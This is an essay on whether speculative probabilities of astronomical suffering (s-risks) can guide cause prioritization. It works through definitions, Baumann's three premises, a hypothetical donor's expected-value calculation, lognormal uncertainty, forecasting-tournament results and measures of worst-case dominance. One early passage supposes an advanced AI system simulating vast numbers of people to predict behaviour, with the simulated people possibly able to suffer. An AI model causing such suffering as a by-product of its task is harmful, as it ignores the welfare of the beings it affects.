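# Whether speculative probabilities of astronomical suffering can guide cause prioritization

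## Suffering risks and the decision a funder faces

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a possible future event or condition that would bring far more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Most scenarios that writers describe involve settling space or creating artificial minds, since either could multiply the number of beings able to suffer. *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) excludes factory farming, despite its scale, because an s-risk would have to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

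An s-risk also differs from an existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor illustrate the difference with a future of 10^35 happy individuals to which some event adds 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy beings would make up one in ten billion of the population, and humanity would have lost hardly any of its potential. Althaus and Gloor still count the event as an s-risk, because 10^25 is an enormous number of sufferers. Writers disagree about where the threshold lies, and the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours warns in its profile *S-risks* that the likelihood of s-risks depends in large part on the definition.

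### How an s-risk could come about

Baumann, who writes for the Center for Reducing Suffering, sorts s-risks by their cause. An agential s-risk comes from someone who means to do harm. For example, in an escalating war fought with advanced technology, one side might try to make the other yield by threatening to bring about the worst outcome it can, and then carry out the threat.

In an incidental s-risk, the suffering is an unwanted by-product that nobody is willing to make sacrifices to avoid. For example, an advanced AI system might simulate vast numbers of people to improve its predictions of human behaviour, and the simulated people might be able to suffer.

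A natural s-risk can arise without a powerful agent. If wild animals lived on many planets and faced hunger, disease and predation as they do on Earth, their total suffering would be astronomical. Baumann would call the same suffering incidental if humans had carried the animals there while making the planets habitable. He worries least about natural s-risks because nobody has yet observed life beyond Earth.

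All of these are guesses, as Baumann acknowledges. He points out that medieval scholars could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and that his examples together might account for only a small fraction of s-risks.

The idea of s-risks is fairly young. Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, revised until 2019) argued that settling space would probably multiply suffering even if humans stayed in control. He put the probability that colonization would cause more suffering than it prevents at about 70%. That figure covers only the direction of the change in suffering, not its size, and it doesn't count happiness. Althaus and Gloor credit Tomasik with essentially coining the term. Their 2016 article for the Center on Long-Term Risk defined it and argued that hardly anyone was working on the problem. Baumann wrote an introduction in 2017, the typology in 2018, and a survey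 of the arguments for and against prioritizing s-risks in 2020.

### Comparing causes

A funder who takes suffering risks seriously still has to decide whether to pay for work on them instead of something else. Cause prioritization means comparing whole problem areas, such as global health and pandemic prevention, to decide where money and work do the most good. According to the EA Forum's *Cause prioritization* page, comparisons between areas have had little attention, although they arguably matter more than comparisons within one. *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters* (Knutsson, 2025) considers astronomical suffering alongside extinction and other disasters, partly because resources spent on one problem are unavailable for others, and partly because measures against one risk may increase another.

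These comparisons usually use expected value, which is the sum of the possible outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. By this measure, a 10% chance of solving a whole problem is worth as much as a guaranteed 10% reduction in it. In *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, 80,000 Hours scores the two equally but acknowledges that a risk-averse person might not.

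The framework splits the good that an extra dollar does into three parts. Scale is how much better the world would be without the problem. Solvability, which others call tractability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of present effort would solve. Neglectedness is a matter of how few resources the problem already receives. Put together, they come to roughly this:

good done per extra dollar ≈ (value of solving the whole problem × fraction that a doubling of effort would solve) ÷ present spending

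Suppose solving a problem would be worth 1 billion units of good. Funders spend 10 million dollars on it, and doubling that amount would solve 1% of it. The extra 10 million dollars would then buy 10 million units, or one unit per dollar. Because the factors multiply, very low solvability can offset very large scale.

S-risks seem to rate highly on scale and neglectedness. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 50 people worldwide work explicitly on reducing them. Their solvability is less clear, since nobody has a track record of preventing them and the results of today's work may not show for centuries. 80,000 Hours also guesses that futures worse than extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is part of why it gives extinction more attention. It adds that so few people have studied s-risks that it is hard to know.

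### Baumann's three premises

Baumann's *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* (2020) bases the case for putting s-risks first on three premises: longtermism, a suffering focus and a worst-case focus. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* builds on the same three.

Longtermism is the view that the value of present actions depends mostly on how they affect the very long-run future. It rests on the claims that when people live doesn't affect how much they matter, and that future beings will probably far outnumber present ones. The main objection is that people alive now may have no reliable way to help, since later decisions can undo whatever they achieve and they get almost no feedback. A related objection is that influence shrinks as the stakes grow. On a simple model, a future with a thousand times as many people has a thousand times as much at stake, but a thousand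 times as many people also shape it, so each has a thousandth of the influence. Baumann replies that the present generation is unusual because it comes before nearly everyone else and can influence its successors without their being able to influence it. DiGiovanni adds that some states of the world, once entered, may last for a very long time. A funder who wants to prevent a bad one needs to predict only the events that lead into it, though it may be hard to work out which states are bad.

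A suffering focus gives priority to preventing severe suffering over other long-term aims, such as human survival or a flourishing civilisation. Some people adopt it because they hold that suffering weighs more than happiness. Others weigh the two equally but expect the future to go badly, or think that a given amount of effort prevents more suffering than it creates happiness. People who are optimistic about the future can also have a suffering focus. Althaus and Gloor of the Center on Long-Term Risk accept that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering in expectation, if the two count equally, but they still recommend work on s-risks. A classical utilitarian, who counts happiness and suffering on one scale, could accept longtermism in full and conclude that preventing extinction does more good for the same money.

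Worst-case focus is the view that preventing the very worst futures is the best way to reduce expected suffering. Baumann explains it with three possible futures. In the first, technology and better morals have ended severe suffering. In the second, factory farms or something similar persist, and there is about as much suffering as today. In the third, an s-risk has come about, and suffering is astronomical. People with a worst-case focus believe the third future would add so much more suffering than the first would remove that preventing it deserves priority, even though it is less likely. Someone who rejects this premise would focus on achieving the first future or on moderately bad futures like the second. Baumann thinks it is hard to argue that s-risks are improbable enough to offset the difference in scale. But he also says it is unclear how much of all future suffering lies in the worst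 cases, and he allows that preventing them might be far less tractable than reducing suffering on a smaller scale.

The case depends on all three premises, so doubt about any one of them weakens it. Without longtermism, a donor who cares about suffering has good reason to help the animals now on farms. Without the suffering focus, the donor might fund extinction prevention instead, and without the worst-case focus, the donor might try to reduce ordinary suffering in ordinary futures. Even moderate doubts add up, since someone who is 70% confident in each premise, and who treats them as independent, should be only about 34% confident in all three. Baumann warns that people can find an assumption plausible and then reason as if it were certain.

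He prefers to treat the premises as matters of degree, and he endorses moderate versions of all three. He concludes that further work on s-risks is valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work". He also thinks that improving political systems, or keeping malevolent people out of power, is good on many moral views and in many futures. A funder could therefore support such work without settling any of the three premises.

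### What the number is for

A funder can estimate the expected suffering from an astronomical risk by multiplying a guessed probability by a guess at how much suffering there would be. Whether that estimate is accurate enough depends on what the funder is deciding, and people use such estimates for at least four different decisions.

Speculative probabilities are easiest to use for showing that a risk is not negligible, because this requires only a rough lower bound. Baumann (2017) argues for such a bound by pointing out that s-risks could arise in many unrelated ways. If we suppose, for illustration, that there are twenty independent scenarios with a 0.1% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is about 2%. Baumann also concludes that s-risks plausibly outweigh present-day suffering in expectation. He may be right, but this compares the sizes of two problems, and a donor has to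 compare what two grants would do about them.

A funder can sometimes choose between projects within a cause without estimating the probability or size of an s-risk. If two research grants address the same s-risk, these factors multiply both estimates equally, so the funder only has to judge which grant reduces the risk more. But if one grant concerns threats in wartime and the other concerns simulated minds, the funder needs to know how much expected suffering each source contributes. Baumann lists this among the questions still to be answered.

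A funder can rank two causes only if the error in the comparison is smaller than the gap between them. 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on* says that a guess at scale within a factor of 10 is enough for a first comparison. The 80,000 Hours staff are stricter about the combined score, and feel reasonably confident that one problem beats another only when their scores differ by at least four points, which is a factor of 100. Some of their scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times better to work on than another. The staff do not believe those results, because a very high score may be a mistake and work on a problem that seems unimportant now may turn out to be useful in unforeseen ways.

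Setting the size of a budget is harder still. A ranking alone would send every dollar to the top cause, so a funder who wants to divide money sensibly must also know how quickly each cause runs out of good uses for it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, launched a fund in May 2026 that divides donations among global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Its researchers estimate how much good the next dollar does for each recipient and how fast that falls as more money arrives. They combine the results across 14 worldviews, meaning sets of moral and empirical assumptions. They acknowledge that the split can be sensitive to whether effects more than 500 years away get any weight.

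### A donor with one million dollars

Suppose a donor has 1 million dollars and is choosing between two grants, each of which would take the whole sum. A "unit" is a fixed amount of suffering, the same for both grants.

Grant A pays for animal welfare work. It would prevent 1 million units of suffering, and the evidence for that is good.

Grant B pays for research on s-risks. An adviser estimates that there is a 1% probability of an s-risk, that 10^20 units of suffering are at stake, and that the research would cut the risk by one part in a billion. The cut is relative: the probability would fall from 1% to 0.999999999%. The expected benefit is therefore

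0.01 × 10^20 × 10^-9 = 10^9 units,

or 1 billion units, which is 1,000 times what grant A achieves.

The adviser's case uncomfortably resembles Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which you give a stranger your money because the stakes of an implausible promise or threat are so vast. Still, the figures of 1% and one part in a billion each look modest on their own, and many people would accept the first as a guess. If the donor takes the product at face value, work on s-risks comes out ahead by a factor of 1,000, well above the hundredfold gap that 80,000 Hours looks for. That is hard to reconcile with the view of Baumann, who favours work on s-risks but does not think it orders of magnitude better than other work, so either Baumann is too cautious or at least one of the adviser's estimates is too generous.

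## Why estimates differ by many orders of magnitude

Suppose a second hypothetical adviser tells the donor that grant B would prevent 1,000 units of suffering, not 1 billion. Both advisers could be careful and honest and still differ by this factor of a million. They may use the term "s-risk" for different futures, or disagree about what the future will be like. They may hold the same beliefs but combine them differently, or one may be more willing to take remote dangers seriously. The donor needs to know why they disagree, because learning more about digital minds won't resolve a disagreement about what "s-risk" means.

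### One term, several definitions

The usual definition of an s-risk compares its suffering only with the suffering in Earth's past, so a large enough civilisation could meet it with very little suffering per person. If 10^35 people lived across many galaxies, nearly all of them happy, and one in 100 billion had a headache in any given year, there would be 10^24 headaches a year. That is about ten trillion a year per human who has ever lived, since the historical total is roughly 10^11 people. If headaches add up, the definition counts both this near-utopia and a future of the same size in which everyone endures constant torture as s-risks.

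The researchers who introduced the term later made its definition stricter, partly because readers found this consequence off-putting. The suffering must now also be significant compared with all the suffering expected in the future. DiGiovanni accordingly writes of suffering "in cosmically significant amounts".

The choice between the two definitions can greatly change the reported probability of an s-risk, even if the forecaster's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a forecaster gives a 45% chance to a vast, happy civilisation with 10^16 units of scattered suffering, and a 0.5% chance to a terrible one with 10^22 units. Suppose also that both totals far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. The forecaster should report a 45.5% chance of an s-risk on the older definition and 0.5% on the newer one. Expected suffering is about 5 × 10^19 units either way, because the terrible future accounts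 for nearly all of it. But if someone multiplies the 45.5% from one document by the 10^22 units from another, the result is 91 times too large.

Under the newer definition, what counts as significant depends on how much suffering a person expects. A pessimist therefore sets a higher threshold than an optimist, and their probabilities refer to different sets of futures. A threshold with a fixed amount and date, such as "at least 10^20 units before the year 3000", would avoid this problem.

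Dates and conditions cause similar confusion in estimates of other catastrophes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts who give a probability of "doom" from AI don't specify a timeframe, and that the word may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or existential catastrophe in general. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers told an audience at Harvard to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Someone who expects regulation to work could, without contradiction, answer 30% on that assumption and 5% without it.

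Published probabilities of s-risks are scarce. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* concedes that nobody can calculate a precise one, and DiGiovanni says only that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction. There are many more estimates for disasters caused by AI. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a mean probability of 14.4% for human extinction within 100 years, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of "doom" at 99.9%. Estimates differ widely even when people answer the same question. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and the concerned participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptical participants' estimate of 0.12%.

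### Six inputs and their product

Two people who agree on a definition can still fill in an estimate with very different numbers. The expected suffering from a civilisation that settles space is roughly this product:

chance of expansion × number of minds × share able to suffer × intensity × duration × chance that nobody prevents it

The chance of expansion contributes least to the differences between estimates, because it can't vary by much unless someone thinks expansion is nearly impossible. Baumann adds that even a civilisation confined to Earth could hold vast numbers of sentient beings, so a low chance of expansion does not bring the total to zero.

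The number of minds has no such limit. A civilisation might consist of biological people on a few planets or of digital minds running on the energy of many stars, and these populations differ by many orders of magnitude. Duration has no such limit either. A bad state that lasts a billion years is seven orders of magnitude longer than one that ends after a century.

Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. DiGiovanni notes that they might on some theories of consciousness, depending on how they are built. These theories affect an estimate of expected suffering only through the probability they lead someone to assign to digital sentience. If digital minds make up most of the future, estimates that use probabilities of 50% and 0.1% will differ by a factor of 500. Anyone who thinks that one being's suffering can count more than another's will also multiply by a moral weight.

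The intensity of suffering depends partly on engineering. Future agents might force huge numbers of digital minds to do computational work. DiGiovanni thinks this s-risk is unlikely by default if designers can easily make minds that do the work without suffering. If this is difficult, some agents may not bother.

Optimists and pessimists disagree most about how much suffering future generations will prevent. Optimists expect these generations to be richer, more capable and kinder, and to remove most severe suffering without help from today's donors. Pessimists point to wild animals, whose suffering people mostly leave alone because they don't care, have other priorities or fear making things worse. DiGiovanni thinks these motives could persist into the far future. In the optimists' favor, few agents want suffering for its own sake, and nobody has direct evidence of anything like an s-risk.

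Even moderate disagreements about these inputs can produce very different final estimates. If one person's figure is five times higher than another's on all six inputs, their products differ by a factor of 5^6, or about 16,000. If the fivefold differences go in random directions, they partly cancel, and the typical gap is a factor of about 50. The size of the gap therefore depends heavily on whether people who are pessimistic about one input tend to be pessimistic about all of them.

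A related problem is that people can split the same future into steps or into pathways when they estimate its probability. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal describes how the election forecaster Nate Silver estimated in 2015 that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, which multiplies to about 1.6%. But a candidate who survives one stage probably has strengths that help in the next, so the later chances should have been higher. Splitting the path to an s-risk into steps can make the s-risk seem too unlikely in the same way. If a civilisation has already created huge numbers of digital minds without caring whether they suffer, a 50% chance that it will start protecting them would be too high.

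Splitting by pathways, by contrast, tends to raise the estimate. In the earlier sum, twenty independent scenarios with a 0.1% chance each gave a total of about 2%. But pathways to an s-risk share causes, such as powerful technology and indifference to outsiders. If all twenty scenarios happen together or not at all, the total is still 0.1%.

### What multiplication does to the donor's estimate

Even one person can get very different totals from the same beliefs. The first adviser gave the donor three single-number guesses and would admit to being unsure of each. Suppose the adviser is 95% confident in the following ranges, which are invented, as the guesses were.

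| Input | Low end | Middle guess | High end | Width in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the s-risk | 10^-3 | 10^-2 | 10^-1 | 2 |
| Suffering at stake, in units | 10^16 | 10^20 | 10^24 | 8 |
| Relative cut in the risk from the grant | 10^-12 | 10^-9 | 10^-6 | 6 |

The lognormal distribution is a natural model for such ranges. The logarithm of the quantity follows the normal bell curve, so an estimate is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. As titotal points out, this distribution tends to arise when people multiply many numbers with independent errors, so it is unsurprising that estimates of existential risk spread over many orders of magnitude.

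Multiplying quantities means adding their logarithms. When the errors are independent, their variances add, and the widths combine like this:

√(2² + 8² + 6²) = √104 ≈ 10.2 orders of magnitude

The median stays at 1 billion units, but the 95% range now runs from about 8,000 units to about 10^14. Grant A prevents 1 million units. Given what the adviser already believes, grant B could therefore do anywhere from about 1/126 as much good as grant A to about 126 million times as much.

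Hardly any of this range comes from the probability of the s-risk, the number people usually argue about. If the donor learned that probability exactly, the range would shrink only from 10.2 orders of magnitude to 10. The rest comes from uncertainty about the amount of suffering and the effect of the grant.

The figure of 10.2 also assumes that the three errors are independent. If the adviser is too optimistic or too pessimistic about all three quantities at once, the widths add up to 16 orders of magnitude. If larger futures are harder for one grant to influence, the errors partly offset each other and the range is narrower.

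The median and the mean of such a distribution are very far apart. The median is the value that the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The mean is the expected value. For a lognormal distribution,

mean = median × exp(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. A 95% range covers 3.92 standard deviations, and 10.2 orders of magnitude are about 23.5 on the natural-logarithm scale, so σ is about 6. The ratio of grant B to grant A has a median of 1,000. Its mean is about 1,000 × 6.2 × 10^7, or roughly 6 × 10^10.

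So the adviser can tell the donor, from the same beliefs, that grant B is 1,000 times or 60 billion times as good as grant A. The adviser's original calculation multiplied three middle guesses, which on this model gave the median benefit, not the expected value.

The larger figure has very little support. Half of the mean comes from a tail of the distribution with a probability of about one in a billion. The cases that contribute most have around 4 × 10^29 units of suffering at stake, some 400,000 times the top of the adviser's range. The adviser never argued for stakes that high. They are included because the adviser chose a bell curve for convenience, and a bell curve has no upper limit.

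Suppose a colleague accepts all three middle guesses but is more sure of them, so that each range covers half as many orders of magnitude. The colleague's mean for grant B is about 89,000 times the value of grant A. Although the two people agree on every median, the less certain one has the stronger case for grant B, with an expected value 700,000 times the colleague's.

The choice of averaging method can also change an estimate, though by less. A forecaster quoted in *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* wavered between 0.2% and 20% on a question about AI, and considered taking the geometric average (the square root of the two numbers' product), which is 2%. The ordinary average is about 10%.

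### How well people forecast remote catastrophes

The largest relevant experiment is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions, and 89 experts, most of them on particular threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and then debated them in mixed teams. They could revise their forecasts throughout. Since nobody could check a forecast for 2100, the organisers tested bonuses for persuasive arguments and for correctly predicting other participants' answers.

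According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. People who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons. A general outlook behind many of the answers could explain this pattern, but so could a shared cause, such as a belief that governments cope badly with emergencies.

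The medians understate how much the participants disagreed. In *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, Grilo (2024) converted the individual forecasts to yearly risks and compared the 95th percentile with the 5th. The 95th percentile was 489,000 times the 5th for extinction caused by AI, and about 5,800 times for nuclear extinction. Grilo left out forecasts of exactly zero, which several participants gave, most of them superforecasters. The mean of the remaining AI forecasts was about nine times the median, so the "average forecast" could refer to either of two quite different numbers.

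Four months of discussion did little to bring the sides together. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that this is less puzzling if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, with little fear of being embarrassed if they were proved wrong, than if they weighed evidence methodically. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range.

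Some participants offered more mundane explanations in comments on the institute's announcement, saying that they had to read hasty notes from near-anonymous teammates and that feedback could take more than a week. Selection probably mattered too. Around half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, where concern about extinction is common. The gap between experts and superforecasters therefore does not isolate the effect of expertise on forecasts.

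Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more badly. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts had given it 8.6%. Both groups were too optimistic about green hydrogen and capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Overall, superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that predicted no change.

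The institute found that correlations between short-range accuracy and beliefs about long-range risk were all close to zero, so a forecaster's short-range record gives a donor little basis for choosing whose view of the far future to adopt. The experts did better on AI, but correctly forecasting a mathematics contest is limited evidence that someone is right about extinction.

The wording of a question can affect estimates more than who answers it. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up, the researchers asked people from the same sample to complete the phrase "1 in X", after showing them examples such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning. The median fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million. The median for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million.

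titotal attributes the drop to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number one has just seen or has in mind. Percentages suggest values between 1 and 99, and odds suggest lotteries. Because the follow-up changed the format and added the examples, it can't show how much each contributed. Nor does it show which answer is better. An employee of the institute expected superforecasters and experts to be less susceptible, which seems likely, but even a much weaker effect would be serious. If the first adviser's 1% moved as far as the graduates' answers did, grant B would go from 1,000 times as good as grant A to about a thousandth as good.

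Some surveys could not detect differences of many orders of magnitude between low estimates. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the lowest of the seven answers was "under 5%", so a respondent whose estimate was 4% would have chosen the same answer as one whose estimate was one in a billion.

Agreement among many estimates is also weak evidence that they are accurate. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered a question about extinction or similar disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower spread than human experts show. But the models learned from much the same text, so their answers amount to far fewer than 241 independent opinions. People also copy one another. titotal describes how a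 well-known thinker might estimate a new risk at 5%, and others then come to treat 5% as the moderate position.

### S-risks are harder still

All of these forecasts concern extinction or something close to it. Estimates of s-risks rest on even less evidence, because no event of that size has ever happened and so there is no base rate.

S-risks have no past trend to extrapolate from, and even plenty of data might not help much. For example, titotal takes a study of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which the number of deaths follows a regular curve, and extends the curve to the whole human population to get a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. But the data cover about three orders of magnitude, and the extension covers another seven. A very slight bend in the curve could make the answer a thousand times lower.

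Forecasters also mostly can't learn from their mistakes about s-risks. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* names slow feedback and the lack of good stand-ins for long-run outcomes as obstacles to forecasting existential risks. An s-risk might come about centuries after it was forecast. Forecasters can be scored on nearer events, such as laws on animal welfare or the treatment of digital minds, but this helps only if those events predict the distant ones, which is itself a guess.

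Expert surveys can fail to measure the relevant risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of risk. The experts' comments showed that the framing of the questions had affected their ratings of AI welfare, so the researchers left those ratings out of their figures and warned readers not to infer from the low ratings that the risk is unimportant. They think the study undercounts risks to animals for the same reason. Animals and digital minds are the most likely victims in many s-risk scenarios.

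### Biases in both directions

People's estimates may follow their hopes or fears because there is so little evidence to correct them. In *Beware underestimating the probability of very bad outcomes*, Vinding uses historical examples to argue that people underestimate how much evil will occur. Germany in 1900 was a colonial power where antisemitism was widespread, but Vinding suspects that the average citizen would have thought the crimes of 1939 to 1945 very improbable. Vinding also notes that cruelty has continued since the Buddhist monk Shantideva wrote a compelling appeal for compassion towards all sentient beings around the year 700.

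Vinding's closest parallel to s-risks concerns animals. Lewis Gompertz, in 1824, and J. Howard Moore, in 1906, argued against exploiting animals before factory farming existed. Both expected things to improve, and Moore predicted that his views would become public opinion and law. Neither seems to have foreseen that the exploitation would grow enormously, or to have worked to prevent this.

These cases are good evidence that people fail to see moral catastrophes coming. They are weaker evidence of how often such catastrophes happen, since Vinding chose them because things went badly. DiGiovanni cites opposing trends, including better health, greater life satisfaction and concern for a wider circle of beings. The historical cases also bear mainly on one input, the chance that nobody prevents the suffering, and don't help a donor estimate how many minds will exist in the future.

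Baumann lists biases that could make people take s-risks too seriously or not seriously enough. Very bad futures are depressing to think about, so wishful thinking may lead people to dismiss them. Optimism bias would have the same effect, but pessimism bias would work against it, and Baumann finds the overall direction unclear. Because of proportion dominance, people feel it is more worthwhile to cut suffering from 10 units to 0 than from 100 to 90, though the reduction is the same. This distorts how much they care about preventing an s-risk, but not their estimate of its probability. The illusion of control makes people overrate their own influence, so it would inflate the donor's estimate of the grant's effect, an input that could already be off by six orders of magnitude.

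Modesty can also lead people to give estimates that are far too high. titotal imagines someone who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and, so as not to seem overconfident, gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so this guess is about 700 times too high. Anyone who says "I can't rule it out, so perhaps 1%" about an s-risk may be making the same mistake.

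Researchers may also be biased because people like to believe that their work matters. Those who study s-risks look for ways that terrible things could happen, and people who look for such possibilities usually find some.

### Finding the source of a gap

One of the donor's advisers says 1 billion units and the other says 1,000. A sensible start is to describe one future in plain terms, with an amount of suffering and a date, and ask both for its probability. If their answers converge, they were using different definitions. One sign of this is that the adviser with the lower probability also gives the higher figure for the suffering at stake, in which case probability multiplied by suffering may have matched from the start.

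If the advisers' estimates still differ, each adviser can write down a number for every input, and the donor can swap these numbers between the two estimates one at a time. If the estimates nearly match once the second uses the first adviser's figure for digital sentience, then the advisers disagree mainly about digital sentience, and the donor can read about that and ignore the other inputs.

Sometimes the advisers agree on every line and still reach different totals, which suggests that they did the arithmetic differently. One may have multiplied medians while the other computed a mean, or one may have treated the steps as independent. The donor should ask for the ranges as well as the middle guesses, because two people with the same middle guesses can reach totals that differ by a factor of 700,000 solely because their ranges differ.

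If the differences between two advisers are modest but all in the same direction, the remaining explanation is temperament. The adviser who gives higher figures for s-risks will probably also give higher figures for nuclear war and pandemics. An adviser whose estimate reflects temperament may change it a good deal when the donor asks for odds instead of a percentage, and may struggle to name any event in the next five years that would change it. More reading about s-risks is unlikely to narrow this gap much. The tournament's participants argued for four months, with money on offer for persuading each other, and few of them changed their minds.

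## Checking whether the worst outcomes dominate the total

Suppose the donor's advisers come to agree on a 1% chance of an s-risk with 10^20 units of suffering. That adds 10^18 units to expected suffering. Whether this is most of the total depends on the other 99% of futures, which the advisers haven't estimated. The s-risk accounts for 91% of expected suffering if those futures contain 10^17 units on average, but only 9% if they contain 10^19.

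People who focus on s-risks assume something like the first case. Baumann examines this assumption in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?* and explains how it affects the choice of work. If the worst futures account for most of the total, it makes sense to study particular scenarios and ways to prevent them. If many different futures contribute, funders do better with measures that help in most of them. So the donor should consider which case is more likely before choosing between, for example, a grant on wartime threats and a grant for better political institutions.

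### Measuring dominance

Baumann gives the name "extreme outcome dominance hypothesis" to the claim that the worst futures account for most expected suffering. To test it, one ranks all possible futures from most suffering to least and takes futures from the top until their probabilities add up to some fraction q, such as 1%. Multiplying each one's suffering by its probability and adding up the results gives S_q, the amount that these futures contribute to expected suffering. S_1 is the contribution of all futures together. Then

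share of the worst fraction q = S_q ÷ S_1

Baumann suggests looking at the worst 1%, 5% or 10% of outcomes. One could say the hypothesis holds if the worst 1% contribute more than half of expected suffering, or the worst 5% more than 80%. He admits that any such threshold is arbitrary.

His other measure is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality:

G = (2 ÷ S_1) × ∫₀¹ S_q dq − 1

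The Gini coefficient is 0 if all futures are equally bad and approaches 1 as a tiny fraction of futures comes to account for all the suffering. Baumann would count a value of at least 0.75 as dominance. For comparison, he puts the coefficient for global income between 0.61 and 0.68.

Either measure can mislead if futures are ranked by how much suffering they contain. Suppose a future civilisation is equally likely to be kind or cruel, and a cruel one causes ten times as much suffering as a kind one. Suppose also a 1% chance that the universe is 10,000 times larger than expected, with 10,000 times as many beings in it. The large universes are then the worst 1% of futures and contain 99% of expected suffering, although half of them have kind civilisations. No grant can change the size of the universe, so this concentration of suffering is no reason to fund work on worst cases.

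Baumann therefore prefers to rank states of the world at some later point, for instance once civilisation has reached a steady state. A state includes what values the powerful hold, how far they cooperate and what their technology can do. Each state is scored by its expected suffering, averaged over what is unknown today, such as the size of the universe. Ranked this way, the example has only a kind state and a cruel state, and the worst 1% of the probability accounts for just under 2% of expected suffering. Baumann thinks the worst cases are more likely to dominate when ranking actual totals of suffering than when ranking states of the world, but the states are what people may be able to influence.

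### Wars, disasters, crime and present suffering

Baumann starts by asking whether the worst cases dominate the total harm from other bad things. Wars offer the best support, since a few of them account for a large part of all war deaths. He finds it plausible, though not completely obvious, that people should concentrate on preventing the worst wars. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) points to an even heavier tail than his caution suggests. In its data on 565 conflicts since the year 1, each with more than 3,000 casualties, the largest wars are so extreme that the average number of casualties at first looks infinite, even though a war can't kill more people than there are. The researchers therefore fit a curve with no upper limit and then convert the result to a scale that stops at the world's population.

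Natural disasters also vary enormously in severity, and it seems right to focus on severe ones, but hardly anyone plans for an earthquake that kills half the population. Police forces spend much of their money on the worst crimes but still investigate lesser ones. Some people think factory farming is by far the largest source of present suffering. Baumann doubts that this is clear, given industrial fishing, insect farming and the animals that people harm incidentally. This last example compares sources of suffering rather than possible futures, but he expects the two to follow similar patterns.

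He then considers why future suffering might be more concentrated. Most futures may contain almost no suffering compared with the physical maximum, which leaves room for some to be vastly worse. But war deaths also span many orders of magnitude, and Baumann is not sure that expected suffering varies by more than about six orders of magnitude between states of the world. People have also described specific ways extreme suffering could come about, such as threats. But they can tell stories about a third world war too, and he thinks large-scale threats are very unlikely to be carried out. He concludes that a significant fraction of resources should go to worst cases and the rest to other outcomes.

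### What six orders of magnitude would imply

Baumann suggests a lognormal distribution for future suffering, which he treats as a product of many independent factors. The question is then how large σ, the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, is. Kobayashi, Yamauchi and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian approach to Lorenz curve using time series grouped data*, give a formula for the share of total income that the poorest households receive if incomes are lognormal. Applied to the other end of the distribution, it becomes

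share of the worst 1% = Φ(σ − 2.33),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and 2.33 is the value that such a variable exceeds 1% of the time. For the worst 5% and 10%, 1.64 and 1.28 replace 2.33.

| σ | 95% range, in orders of magnitude | Worst 1% | Worst 5% | Worst 10% | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 9% | 26% | 39% | 0.52 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 37% | 64% | 76% | 0.84 |
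| 3 | 5.1 | 75% | 91% | 96% | 0.97 |
| 3.5 | 6.0 | 88% | 97% | 99% | 0.99 |

The measures sometimes give different results. At σ = 2, the Gini coefficient is well above Baumann's 0.75, but the worst 1% of futures account for only 37% of expected suffering, below the 50% threshold.

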